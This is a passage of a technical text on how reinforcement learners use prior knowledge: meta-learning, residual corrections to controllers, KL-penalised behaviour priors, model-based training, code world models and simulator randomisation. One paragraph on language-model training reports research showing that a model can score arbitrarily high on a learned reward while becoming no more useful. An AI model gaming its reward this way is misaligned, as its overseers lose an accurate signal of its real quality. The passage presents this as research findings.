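A learner can also get its prior from practice on related tasks. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent neural network on many tasks from a chosen distribution. The network's memory lasts through all the episodes of one task and resets before the next. Training maximises the total reward over each task, so the network learns to explore early and use what it finds later. Its weights act as the prior, and its memory holds what it has learned about the current task.

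On random environments with 10 states and 5 actions, the trained network earned an average total reward of 156 over 10 episodes, compared with 138 for posterior sampling. Over 100 episodes, posterior sampling was slightly ahead, with 1,940 against 1,914. The network did better over 10 episodes even though posterior sampling had the true distribution of environments as its prior. Duan and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to stop exploring sooner when it had fewer episodes.

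How well a learned prior works also depends on what the learner estimates from earlier tasks. In another test by Simchowitz and colleagues, six actions formed two groups, and actions in the same group tended to have similar rewards. After 5,000 practice tasks, posterior sampling that had learned the rewards' averages and correlations did nearly as well as it did with the correct prior. A version that learned only the averages levelled off at a much lower reward because it treated the actions as unrelated.

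A learned prior may fail on unfamiliar tasks, because training does not penalise mistakes on tasks outside the chosen distribution. For example, Duan's group also trained a network to find a target in a maze, and the target stayed in the same place for all the episodes of a task. If the target moved between episodes, the network would probably return to the old location, and it would not have practised searching again.

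Even a little novelty can make the bound for short tasks useless. If 5% of new tasks are of a kind that never came up in practice, the learned prior is at least 0.05 away from the true distribution, no matter how much more practice there is on the old kinds of task. For posterior sampling over 10 steps, the bound is then 10, which is all the reward available.

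## Starting from an existing controller or policy

Many machines already have a controller that works fairly well. An engineer may have designed it from a model of the machine, or a program may have learned it by imitating recorded demonstrations. Such a controller contains knowledge of the dynamics in the form of actions instead of predictions. A learner can add a correction to the controller's action, or it can learn a new policy and pay a penalty for departing from the old one. Both approaches can save a lot of data when the controller is roughly right, but they can keep the learner from ever trying a better strategy if the controller is badly wrong.

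### Adding a correction to the controller's action

A *residual policy* is a learned correction that the learner adds to the action of an existing controller. If $\pi_0(s)$ is the controller's action and $f(s)$ is the output of a neural network, the machine carries out

$$a = \pi_0(s) + f(s)$$

Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, point out that the learner can treat the controller as part of the environment. The correction $f$ then becomes the action in a modified decision process, with transitions

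$$P_0(s'\mid s,f) = P\big(s'\mid s,\ \pi_0(s)+f\big)$$

Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions can solve this process. The algorithm doesn't need to differentiate the controller, so the controller can be a list of if-then rules or a planning program. A learned correction to the action can also make up for noisy sensors, whereas a learned correction to a model's equation improves only the model's predictions.

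If the controller were the energy rule for swinging up a pendulum, the correction would have to supply the first push and learn to balance the rod at the top, but it could stay close to zero for the rest of the swing.

A network with random weights would add random corrections to a good controller's actions and could make it perform badly from the first step. Silver and colleagues therefore set the weights of the network's last layer to zero, so the correction starts at zero in every state. The earlier layers keep their random weights, so training can still change the output.

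Their algorithm also trains a *critic*, a second network that estimates the Q-function, and adjusts the policy towards actions with high estimates. The critic's first estimates are arbitrary, so they could make even a perfect controller worse. To avoid this, the algorithm trains only the critic until the critic's error falls below a threshold. Performance still dropped early in training, then recovered. A stricter threshold made the drop smaller but had little effect on the total training time.

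### What the first experiments found

Silver's group tested the method on a simulated robot arm that received a reward only when an object was at its target. The table shows approximate success rates, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Controller alone | Learning from scratch | Controller with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a cube | 50% | nearly 100% after 2 million steps | 100% after about as many steps, but 90% with a tenth of the data |
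| Push a slippery cube | 45% | 100% | 100% after about as many steps |
| Pick up and place a cube | 50% | 100% | 100% after 1 million steps, nearly ten times fewer |
| Drag a cube with a hook, using noisy sensors | 15% | almost never succeeded | 80% |
| Drag varied objects with a hook over hidden bumps | 55% | almost never succeeded | just under 80% |

In the hook tasks, a robot that acts at random hardly ever earns a reward to learn from. A controller that succeeds even 15% of the time supplies those rewards. To measure how much of the gain came from these early successes, Silver and colleagues tested a learner that used the controller only to choose some of its exploratory actions. Its results typically fell about midway between learning from scratch and learning a correction to the controller. With the noisy sensors, it began to succeed only after 5 million steps. The controller therefore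 helps both by producing early successes and by giving the policy a better starting point.

The initial controller can also be learned from data instead of designed by an engineer. In a sixth task, the researchers learned a model from 15,000 steps of data, used 500 more to build a controller from it, and then trained a correction. The corrected controller performed better than the original model-based one, and the whole process took less data than learning from scratch, even counting those 15,500 steps.

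Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, developed the same idea independently and tested it on a real arm that had to insert a block between two standing blocks without knocking them over. A hand-designed controller moved the gripper towards the gap, while a learned correction dealt with contact and friction, which are hard to model. When the standing blocks were straight, the arm succeeded in all 20 attempts with or without the correction. When the researchers randomly turned the blocks by 20 degrees, the controller succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts alone and in 15 with the correction. After about 8,000 samples, or three hours of training, the correction had learned to nudge the blocks into place.

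### A controller that assumes the wrong friction

Silver and colleagues tested a controller that relied on a false physical assumption. They tuned it for a cube with a sliding friction coefficient of 1.0, then gave it a more slippery cube with a coefficient of 0.18. The robot often pushed too hard and sent the cube off the table, or pushed it back and forth across the target. With a learned correction, the robot eventually succeeded every time.

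Learning the correction took about as many steps to reach that level as learning from scratch, but the robot performed far better during training. The controller therefore saves data when a user needs only a modest improvement on the 45% success rate, but little or none when the user needs a perfect one.

Johannink and colleagues tested a simpler error by adding a constant bias to every command in simulation. The controller alone got much worse as the bias increased, but the learner's performance stayed steady because it only had to learn an opposite correction. In both experiments, the correction could grow large enough to cancel the error.

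### Limiting the correction

That freedom can do damage during training. In *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues (2025) applied an unrestricted correction to a pretrained policy that moved a can using camera images. The success rate fell to zero soon after training began, although it later recovered. A real robot could drop or break many objects before recovering.

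One remedy is to limit the size of the correction. Policy Decorator, which Dodeja's group used for comparison, does this and also gradually increases the share of corrected actions. But the limit can prevent the robot from learning the right action. Suppose actions range from $-1$ to 1, the controller pushes with 0.8, and the object needs a push of 0.2. If the limit is 0.1, the robot can never push with less than 0.7, however long it trains. The limit makes the controller a hard prior, and the designer has to choose the limit before knowing how wrong the controller is.

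Dodeja and colleagues instead limit where the learner makes corrections. Their robot uses the pretrained policy's action unchanged when that policy seems confident, and adds a correction only when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold $\tau$. They measure uncertainty either by the distance from the current state to the nearest state in the policy's training data, or by how much several separately trained policies disagree. The threshold shrinks during training according to

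$$\tau = U e^{-t/k}$$

where $t$ is the number of steps so far and $U$ and $k$ are settings. With $k$ at 200,000, the threshold falls to 37% of its starting value after 200,000 steps and to 5% after 600,000. In the end the learner can correct every action.

They also changed the critic. Many pretrained policies choose randomly among several good actions, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. The state and the correction alone don't show which action the policy chose, so their critic receives the sum of the policy's action and the correction. In simulated manipulation tasks, the full method beat or matched all the alternatives, including Policy Decorator, though its performance also dipped at first.

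Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2026), in *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique*, let either the old controller or a new policy choose the whole action at each step, without corrections. The controller chooses most actions at first, and the new policy gradually takes over until it works alone. They compared this method with a learned correction in two simulations. In one, an underwater vehicle had to reach a target without entering a contaminated area. In the other, a robot had to collect a moving treasure on its way to a goal. The table shows results with TD3, a standard learning algorithm, over the last 300,000 of 3 million steps.

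| Method | Vehicle reaches target | Robot reaches goal | Robot collects treasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Learning from scratch | 76% | 32% | 99.9% |
| Controller with correction | 96% | 76% | 99.3% |
| Gradual handover | 99% | 94% | 99.8% |

With the correction, the robot learned to collect the treasure but no longer reached the goal every time. The reward may partly explain this, because it depends on the distance from the goal, so a robot circling near it loses little at each step. Bolychev's group chose both tasks to suit a method that starts from a working controller, so the advantage of the handover may be smaller on other tasks.

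### Predictive controllers and pretrained robot policies

*Model predictive control* uses a model to plan a short sequence of actions, carries out the first one, and plans again. *Residual MPC* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) added a learned correction to a controller of this kind for a humanoid robot. The controller planned 100 times a second, but it used a simplified model that left out individual joint torques, and it did not prevent the robot's legs from hitting each other.

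In simulation, the correction widened the range of forward speeds the robot could follow by about 78%. It also learned to keep the knees apart during fast turns and coped with uneven ground despite training only on a flat floor. It reached a higher reward than a policy trained from scratch and needed fewer samples. However, planning for thousands of simulated robots made each sample slower to generate, so training took three to four hours instead of 30 minutes despite the smaller number of samples.

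In this case, staying close to the controller helped. The policy trained from scratch followed a similar range of speeds by tapping its feet rapidly and gliding across the floor, which would probably not work on a real robot. The corrected policy took clear steps and visited states close to those of the original controller. Jeon and colleagues also ran the corrected policy on the real humanoid, but kept the tests gentle to protect the hardware.

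Corrections are also useful for large pretrained policies, because retraining them is expensive and can make them unstable. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy that imitates 20 human demonstrations and keeps it fixed. A person watches the robot practise and takes over when it is about to fail. The correction network learns to copy the difference between the person's action and the policy's action. The learner also receives a penalty for the steps just before the person took over.

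On five real tasks, such as routing a cable around an obstacle and plugging it in, ten minutes of Res-HIL training beat both retraining the whole policy with human help and learning a correction without human help. The final policies also outperformed policies trained to imitate 100 demonstrations. It is less clear whether Res-HIL saves human effort, since collecting the 100 demonstrations took 30 to 60 minutes and its training sessions lasted 20 to 45 minutes.

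Iavorskaia and colleagues describe a related method, HiL-ResRL, that adds corrections to frozen vision-language-action models, which are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Dodeja's group expects its own method to work on such models if their uncertainty can be measured reliably, but tested it only on smaller policies.

### A penalty for departing from a reference policy

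A learner can also train a complete new policy $\pi$ and pay a penalty when it departs from a reference policy $\pi_0$. Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, call the reference a *behaviour prior*. The usual penalty is $\alpha$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}$$

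This is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the new policy favours actions that the reference rarely takes. The number $\alpha$ sets how heavily departures from the reference are penalised.

To find the best policy in a given state, let $Q(a)$ be the value of action $a$, including all later rewards and penalties. The learner chooses probabilities $\pi(a)$ that add up to 1 and maximise

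$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \alpha\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot help, so the derivative with respect to $\pi(a)$ must be the same number $c$ for every action:

$$Q(a) - \alpha\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} - \alpha = c$$

Solving for $\pi(a)$ gives

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\alpha}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is therefore proportional to the reference times $\exp(Q/\alpha)$.

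Suppose the reference policy takes one action with probability 0.001 and the only other action with probability 0.999. The new policy takes both equally often when the rare action's Q-value is higher by $\alpha\ln 999$, which is about 0.69 at $\alpha = 0.1$. With a gap of 1.15, it chooses the rare action 99% of the time. If the rare action's reference probability were ten times smaller, the required gap would rise by only 0.23. But an action that the reference policy never takes keeps probability zero, however high its Q-value.

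The formula resembles Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior and $\exp(Q/\alpha)$ in place of the likelihood. However, more data can strengthen a likelihood without limit, whereas here they only make the estimate of $Q$ more accurate. If the rare action's true advantage is 0.5, the best penalised policy takes it only 13% of the time, however much data the learner collects. For the data to override the prior, the designer has to reduce $\alpha$ during training, as with a penalty for violating an equation.

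Penalising large corrections has a similar effect. If the reference and the new policy both add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to their mean actions, the KL divergence is the squared distance between those means, divided by $2\sigma^2$. Res-HIL penalises the squared size of the correction.

Reinforcement learning of language models commonly uses the KL penalty, with the model as it was before this training serving as the reference. The reward often comes from a network that predicts human ratings, and the penalty is meant to keep the model's output close to the kind of text on which those predictions are reliable. Evidence that this helps is mixed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that the penalty acted much like stopping training early, with no measurable gain in true quality at a given distance from the reference. *Catastrophic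 Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if extreme reward errors are common enough in the reference model's outputs, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying close to the reference and becoming no more useful. The penalty can also hinder training when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a method for training models to reason, omits it because such models need to move far from their starting point.

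### When a behaviour prior slows learning

Tirumala and colleagues train the reference alongside the policy but hide some information from it. For example, a reference that observes a robot's joints but not its destination can learn how to walk but not where to go. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot had to push a box to one target and then walk to another. Many learners mastered the walking but never discovered the reward for moving the box. A reference that observed the joints and the box helped most. One that received all the policy's information copied the policy and was less useful.

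A reference trained on good behaviour can also favour the wrong action. Suppose a light is on half the time, and the right action is $-1$ when it is on and $+1$ when it is off, but the reference's input doesn't include the light. If its actions must follow a single bell curve, the closest fit is centred on 0, which is never the right action. Tirumala's group reduced this problem with a two-level reference that first picks a general movement and then the joint commands. On a box-pushing task, the average KL divergence between policy and reference was 2.6 with two levels and 11.4 with one.

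The clearest negative transfer came in a task where a simulated ball had to push two boxes together. The references came from an earlier task in which the ball pushed one of two boxes to a target. Two-level references sped up learning, but single-level ones slowed it down. Some of the single-level references had already performed poorly on the earlier task, and learning improved when the researchers discarded them. Checking a reference's performance on its original task is therefore an easy precaution, though a good result there doesn't guarantee that the reference suits the new task.

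Keeping part of the old policy fixed can also limit final performance. In another test, a four-legged robot had to jump over gaps of different widths. One learner kept the joint-level controller from an earlier walking task and learned only how to direct it. It learned to jump small gaps but not large ones. A second learner trained a new joint-level controller, with a penalty for departing from the old one, and learned to jump gaps of every width.

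### Exploration trapped near a poor controller

A learner that starts from a poor controller may never abandon it, even when allowed to, because small changes can reduce the reward. For example, a pendulum's motor might produce only half the torque needed to hold the rod horizontal, while its controller always pushes straight towards the top. Friction eventually brings the rod to rest 30 degrees from hanging straight down. A slightly weaker push leaves the rod lower, so small, steady corrections all earn less reward. Rocking the rod back and forth would get it to the top, but this also earns less reward at first.

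Random exploration may not help much. If the learner varies its actions around the controller's with a standard deviation of 0.1, it deviates by 0.5 or more in a given direction about once in 3.5 million steps. At twenty steps a second, that is about once every two days. Larger variations would find the better action sooner, but they would also disrupt the controller where it works well.

Dodeja and colleagues observed this kind of confinement when they kept the uncertainty threshold constant, and the learner's performance stayed close to that of the original policy. Letting the threshold fall to zero solved the problem, but if it fell too quickly, the robot explored so aggressively that its performance dropped and had trouble recovering. Learning was slow if the threshold fell too slowly.

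Their method also assumes that a confident policy is usually right. In two simulated kitchen tasks, the original policy was trained on recordings that included a lot of aimless movement. Those recordings covered many of the states, so the distance measure rated the policy as confident even where its actions were useless, and the learner failed to improve on it. Measuring disagreement between several policies worked better, because policies trained on aimless movement are less likely to choose the same action.

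## Training inside a simulator or learned model

A learner that practises on a model of its environment can try actions that would break a real machine or that would otherwise take days to find by chance. Each attempt needs only computing time, so millions of simulated trials can replace thousands of real ones. However, the policy can improve in the model without improving at the real task.

### How a policy trains on imagined experience

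Richard Sutton's Dyna, from 1991, is the classic version of the loop:

1. Act in the real environment and store each transition.
2. Fit a model to the stored transitions.
3. Start from a stored state, choose an action, and compute the next state and reward with the model.
4. Update the policy or the Q-function with this imagined transition as if it were real.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, then go back to step 1.

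MBPO, the model-based learner in the pendulum example, is a modern descendant of Dyna. It trains several neural networks to predict the next state and reward, and updates its policy with the model-free algorithm SAC. MBPO is commonly set to generate 400 imagined transitions per real one, so for a pendulum that takes 20 steps a second, it would generate 8,000 for each second of swinging.

Engineers can also write the model as a simulator based on the laws of mechanics, and language models now write environment programs from a description of the rules. A learner with such a model can train before it has any real data. But if nobody corrects the simulator afterwards, it acts as a hard prior, and more practice only fits the policy more closely to the simulator's mistakes.

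### How small errors accumulate

Suppose the model has a 1% chance at each step of leaving the path that the real environment would have taken. About 5% of imagined runs will have left it after 5 steps, and about 63% after 100 steps ($1 - 0.99^{100}$). The simulation lemma bounds the error in value that such per-step errors can cause.

In a machine that moves smoothly, whether a model's prediction error grows or stays small depends on the machine's position. Take a frictionless pendulum with $I = 1$ and $G = 9.8$, at rest near the upright position with the motor off. If the model's starting angle is off by 0.1 degrees, its prediction is off by about 1 degree after one second and roughly 25 degrees after two. For small swings around the hanging position, the same initial error stays at about 0.1 degrees. On the real pendulum, a policy can receive a new angle measurement at each step and react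 to it. A run inside the model has no new measurements, so each prediction starts from the previous, slightly wrong one.

### How optimisation selects errors

A model can also mislead a learner in a single step. Suppose 100 actions are all worth 0, and a model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate will be about 2.5, so a learner that picks that action expects 2.5 and gets 0. The highest estimate would be about 1.5 with 10 actions and about 4.9 with a million, so the overestimate grows as the learner considers more actions.

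If the actions differ in true value, the search is still useful, though less than it appears. Suppose the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 100 estimates is then about 3.5, but that action's true value is only about 1.8, while the best action is worth about 2.5. If the errors are three times as large, the chosen action has an estimate of about 7.9 and a true value of about 0.8.

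*Model exploitation* occurs when a policy scores well in a model by using the model's errors and then does badly in the real environment. A policy that trains for many steps has more opportunity to do this than one that makes a single choice, because it can also learn to steer towards states that the model overrates. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) found this pattern when language models served as the model of a multiplayer strategy game. Unless the other players' moves were given, plans looked better in the language model than they turned out to be, and the agent picked actions that the language model overrated. Still, a policy that learned to copy successful play did nearly as well with 1,000 games generated by the language model as with 1,000 real ones, though 2,000 generated games were less useful than 2,000 real ones.

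### The same algorithm with and without imagined data

In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) tested whether imagined experience helps by comparing MBPO with SAC, which is the same algorithm without the imagined transitions, using identical settings. Imagined transitions made up 95% of each MBPO training batch. They trained with six random seeds on each of 21 tasks, 6 from OpenAI Gym and 15 from the DeepMind Control Suite, two collections of simulated robot tasks that run on the same physics engine.

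In Gym, MBPO learned at least as fast as SAC on every task and often much faster. In six of the 15 Control Suite tasks, it never did better than a random policy, although SAC made progress on all six. In the other nine, it learned about as fast as SAC or more slowly.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil measured model error as the distance between the predicted and true outcomes (next state and reward together), divided by the size of the true outcome. This error settled well below 25% on all six Gym tasks. It settled above 25% on the failed Control Suite tasks, and above 100% on those with a one-legged hopper, which is worse than predicting zero for everything. These are errors in single-step predictions from states in the training data, so errors accumulating over long imagined runs cannot explain the failures.

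Better tuning did not prevent these failures either. The researchers tried 174 combinations of settings on two of the failed tasks. Some reduced the model's error, but none led to consistent learning. Increasing the share of imagined data in each batch lowered rewards, and even a small share seriously harmed performance on a task in which a humanoid has to stand up.

Replacing the learned model with the simulator itself, which makes no errors, let MBPO improve on tasks where it had failed completely. But on four of the six tasks tested, it still did not consistently learn faster than SAC, so part of the problem lies in how the algorithm uses imagined data. Periodically resetting the policy and critic networks helped MBPO on some tasks, but it helped SAC more.

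A second Dyna-style algorithm, ALM, also failed on six tasks when trained on imagined data but learned them well without it. However, DreamerV3 trains its policy entirely inside a learned model and does very well in the Control Suite, so the problem is not universal.

### What the follow-up repaired

In *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025), Barkley and Fridovich-Keil traced most of the failures to two details of how MBPO trains its model.

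The first problem is that the networks can underestimate rewards. Each network predicts the next state and the reward together, and training minimises their combined error. Rewards in the Control Suite lie between 0 and 1, so when the other outputs have a larger scale, reward errors contribute little to the total. On the humanoid task, the networks predicted rewards near zero even where the real ones were much higher. Nearly all the training data were imagined, so the critic's value estimates also fell, and the policy had no useful signal to learn from. Rescaling each output by its own average and spread solved this.

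MBPO also predicts the change in the state instead of the next state. This builds in a mild prior assumption that most quantities change little from one step to the next. On the humanoid task, predicting the change made the predictions far more uncertain than predicting the next state directly.

With both changes, MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks that the follow-up counts as failures, one more than the first paper counted. It also kept its good results in Gym. Neither change was enough alone. MBPO still failed on the two hopper tasks. Removing a contact sensor's reading, which jumps when the foot touches the floor, brought MBPO level with SAC on one of them but not the other. The networks describe each output with a single bell curve, which is a poor fit for a reading that jumps.

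Because all these models were learned from data, the two studies show what model error in general can do to a policy, but do not measure the harm from a wrong simulator or equation that a person supplied. They do show that a designer can add a harmful assumption without noticing. For example, predicting changes instead of states caused no visible trouble in Gym, where researchers had usually tested MBPO.

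### Environment programs written by language models

A program can be a much more accurate model than a neural network when the environment follows definite rules. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules of a game and recordings of only five matches. Gemini wrote a Python program that lists the legal moves, computes the next state and detects the end of the game. Automatic tests compared the program with the recordings, and Gemini corrected any errors, up to 500 times.

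For five games without hidden information, including Connect Four and a new variant of chess, the language model needed an average of 2 to 17 calls to produce programs that correctly predicted at least 99.9% of 10,000 new transitions. A planner that searched for moves with these programs matched or beat Gemini choosing moves directly in nine of ten games. This comparison somewhat overstates the planner's strength, because Gemini often lost by attempting an illegal move. Illegal moves decided all 200 of its backgammon games and 189 of its 200 games of the chess variant.

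Gin rummy, which has hidden cards and a complicated scoring phase, was the clearest failure. After 500 calls, the program still mispredicted roughly a fifth to a quarter of new transitions. The agent forfeited 94% of its games against a planner with the true rules.

Lehrach and colleagues also trained policies inside the programs for 10 million steps, which is closer to Dyna than planning is. The training opponent chose its moves at random. In Connect Four, the resulting policy beat random opponents in nearly every game but lost all 200 games to the planner, which used the same kind of program. The planner had the advantage of searching before each move, but the policy's training environment was also inaccurate. Although the program had the rules of Connect Four exactly right, the random opponent played nothing like a good player.

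A language model seems to work less well when it predicts each next state directly than when it writes a program to do so. In a test from *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a planner scored 7.5 with a generated program, the same as with the true environment. A simple rule with no model scored 5.0, and random actions scored 3.8. The planner scored 0 with a language model's direct predictions. Invented transitions may not be the only cause of that score, because the planner looked ahead two steps instead of three and unreadable replies counted as doing nothing.

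Randomness makes programs harder to write and test. *CASSANDRA* (2026) points out that WorldCoder, an earlier system that writes its program from interaction data, assumes the environment is deterministic, and that later probabilistic systems had not been tested in complex random environments.

### Why a more accurate model can give a worse policy

A model with low average prediction error can still produce a poor policy, because a policy's value can depend on a few states where one decision matters a great deal. The model is trained for one goal and used for another, a problem called *objective mismatch*. For example, a map that is perfect except that it still shows a collapsed bridge has a smaller average error than a map that puts every street 10 metres too far east, but it may direct a driver to a river they can't cross. Similarly, the Furuta pendulum's fitted constants predicted accelerations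 well but failed in the controller.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) measured how a missing rule affects a planner in a small board game. If a game reaches the move limit, a tiebreak based on the remaining pieces decides it. This happens in only 2.5% of random games but about half of those between competent players. A language model wrote a program to simulate the game but left out the tiebreak. The program correctly predicted every transition in its sample of random games and was right about more than 98% of the states that a planner visited. Over 4,800 games, a planner using a hand-built equivalent of the program scored 40.4% against a planner with the true rules, while an equal opponent scored 49.5%.

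If a test uses $N$ random games and each has probability $p$ of triggering the missing rule, all of them miss it with probability $(1-p)^N$. Aguilar Martín multiplies this by the harm the omission does in play:

$$\text{danger} = \text{cost in play}\times(1-p)^N$$

With $p = 0.025$, the chance of missing the rule is 60% after 20 games, 8% after 100 and 0.6% after 200. For a rule that decides one random game in 10,000, the chance of missing it is still 82% after 2,000 games.

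The formula covers only the failure to observe the rule. In these tests, the language model translated written rules into code, but when the instructions left the rule out, it also failed to infer the rule from examples, and more examples did not help.

Testing on the states that good play reaches is far more effective than testing on random games. In another game, which Aguilar Martín built to show the problem, a program with a wrong account of the hidden information passed 2,000 random games without error and then lost every game it was used for. Replacing one of the 2,000 with a game played by a trusted planner exposed four errors. However, someone who faces an unfamiliar environment may not have a trusted planner.

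### Writing the program during play

In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the agent gets no rules and has to discover the mechanics and the goal. Every action counts against its score. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) had a language model write a program for each game and revise it until the program reproduced everything observed so far. Rodionov told the agent to plan with the program, and a helper tool stopped the plan as soon as the real game differed from the prediction. The agent solved 8 of 25 games with GPT-5.4 and 15 with GPT-5.5.

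*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared several versions of the agent to find out which parts of this design mattered. All could run code, but only some had to maintain a full program of the game. The scores below combine the levels completed with the number of actions used, relative to people playing for the first time.

| Language model and reasoning effort | Written notes only | Notes and program | Program with simplification and replay checks |
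|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 74.8 |

Requiring a program lowered the score in three of the four settings. The version that also checked the program against recorded play scored highest in all four, but used about two to three times as much computation as the version with notes. It also had ready-made templates and regular prompts to simplify the program, so the checks may not explain all of its advantage. Each version played each game only once per setting, and a version could do very badly in a single game. In one, the version with checks scored 4.8 and the version with notes scored 90.6.

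The later GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest effort, completed all 183 levels with either the checked program or notes. It took 7,758 actions with the program and 10,111 with notes, compared with 17,135 for people. The games were public before that model came out, so its training data may have included some of them.

### Reading the program instead of training in it

If the environment's source code is available, a language model can read it and write a policy directly. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, gave a coding agent based on GPT-6 Astra the true source code of 16 simulated tasks. The agent could test and revise its policies in the environment, and the researchers counted every step these tests took. The table shows how many steps each method needed to reach a set level of performance on three of the tasks.

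| Task | Model-free learner | DreamerV3 | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key and open a door | never reached | 400,000 | 1,789 |
| Land a spacecraft without wind | 2.1 million | 1.1 million | 20,316 |
| Walk on two legs | 633,333 | 2.2 million | 529,773 |

The savings are very large on the first two tasks but small on the third, which requires precise continuous control. In a separate test that used only recorded data, the agent did worse than the best standard methods on simulated walking and hand manipulation.

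A comparison by Zhang and colleagues suggests that much of the savings came from the language model's general knowledge and programming ability rather than from the source code. Without the code, the same agent scored lower on eight tasks, higher on three and the same on five. The code mattered more in a simulated kitchen where the agent had only recorded data, little of it showing complete success. There, the code raised the average score from 41 to 96.

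A policy written for one version of an environment can also fail in another. On one StarCraft map, the agent's policy won 85% of battles when units had a sight range of 9. When the range was 5, the policy won 4%, and a version revised without new trials won 2%. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm won 95% at that range.

### Short imagined runs and penalties for uncertainty

The simplest remedy for accumulating error is to keep imagined runs short. MBPO starts each run from a state the real machine has visited and uses the critic to estimate the rewards after the run ends. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found that single-step runs worked about as well in Gym as the original algorithm's longer runs, but their single-step runs did not prevent the failures in the Control Suite. Short runs stop errors from compounding, but a learner can still exploit an error in a single step or be misled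 by it.

Another remedy is to train an *ensemble* of several networks and use their disagreement to measure uncertainty. The learner can discard imagined transitions on which the networks disagree, or subtract a penalty from the reward. Suppose one well-tested action is worth 1, and its estimate has a typical error of about 0.1. Fifty untested actions are each worth 0, and their estimates have typical errors of about 1. The best-looking untested action will appear to be worth about 2.2, so the learner will prefer it. If the learner subtracts twice the typical error from each estimate, that action drops to 0.2 and the tested one to 0.8, so the learner chooses correctly.

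Ensemble disagreement reveals model error only if the networks disagree where they are wrong. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested M2AC and MACURA, two algorithms derived from MBPO, on the humanoid task. Both reject uncertain transitions, and M2AC also penalises uncertainty, yet neither did better than a random policy. Both algorithms learned once the researchers fixed how the underlying networks were trained. An ensemble whose members share a false assumption can agree on a wrong answer, and so can several simulators that all leave out friction.

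Penalties also discourage exploration. If one of the untested actions has a true value of 2, a learner with a large penalty may never try it. This is acceptable when the learner has only old data or when a mistake would be dangerous, but it is a serious drawback when real trials are easy to run.

### Randomising the simulator

Engineers who don't know a machine's exact friction or mass can train a policy on many simulators with different values. In this method, called *domain randomisation*, each simulated episode draws new parameters $\xi$ from a chosen range, and training maximises the average value

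$$\mathbb E_{\xi}\big[V_\xi(\pi)\big]$$

When a policy is trained to maximise its average return across a range of simulators, an error that exists in only a few of them has little effect on the average, so the policy gains less by exploiting it. Robust planning instead maximises the return in the worst simulator of the range. A policy with a memory can also use the machine's response to its first movements to identify which kind of machine it is controlling.

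OpenAI's *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) gives unusually clear evidence that a policy trained entirely in simulation can work on a real robot. A robot hand had to turn a block to a series of target orientations without dropping it. The policy trained with randomised physics and sensors reached a median of 13 targets in a row on the real hand, while one trained without any randomisation reached a median of 0. Training with randomisation took about 100 years of simulated experience instead of 3.

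Randomising a simulator's parameters assumes that the true values lie somewhere in the chosen range, rather than that one set of values is right. It cannot help with effects that the simulator leaves out, such as a cable stretching. A wider range is more likely to include the true values, but it can also make the policy too cautious. For example, a grip that works on both dry and oily surfaces may be tighter than a dry surface needs.

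### Correcting the simulator with real trials

Data from the real system can be used to correct a simulator's errors. In *Using Inaccurate Models in Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel, Quigley and Ng (2006) run the current policy on the real machine and record its path. At each time step, they add to the model's prediction the difference between what happened and what the model predicted, so that the corrected model reproduces the real path exactly. The algorithm uses the corrected model to find a small improvement to the policy, tests it on the real machine, and repeats.

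The model therefore only has to predict how a small change in the policy will change the result. Suppose a model predicts that a car will stop in 10 metres, but the real car takes 12, so the correction adds 2 metres. If the model also predicts that braking slightly harder will shorten the stop by half a metre, the learner tries that next, and the real stop gets shorter even if the true reduction is only 0.3 metres. The method fails if the model predicts an improvement when the change actually makes the result worse, for example on ice, where harder braking can lock the wheels and lengthen the stop. Abbeel and colleagues proved that their algorithm gets close to the best local performance if the model's derivatives are accurate enough, and it needed only a few real trials to improve how a radio-controlled car drove.

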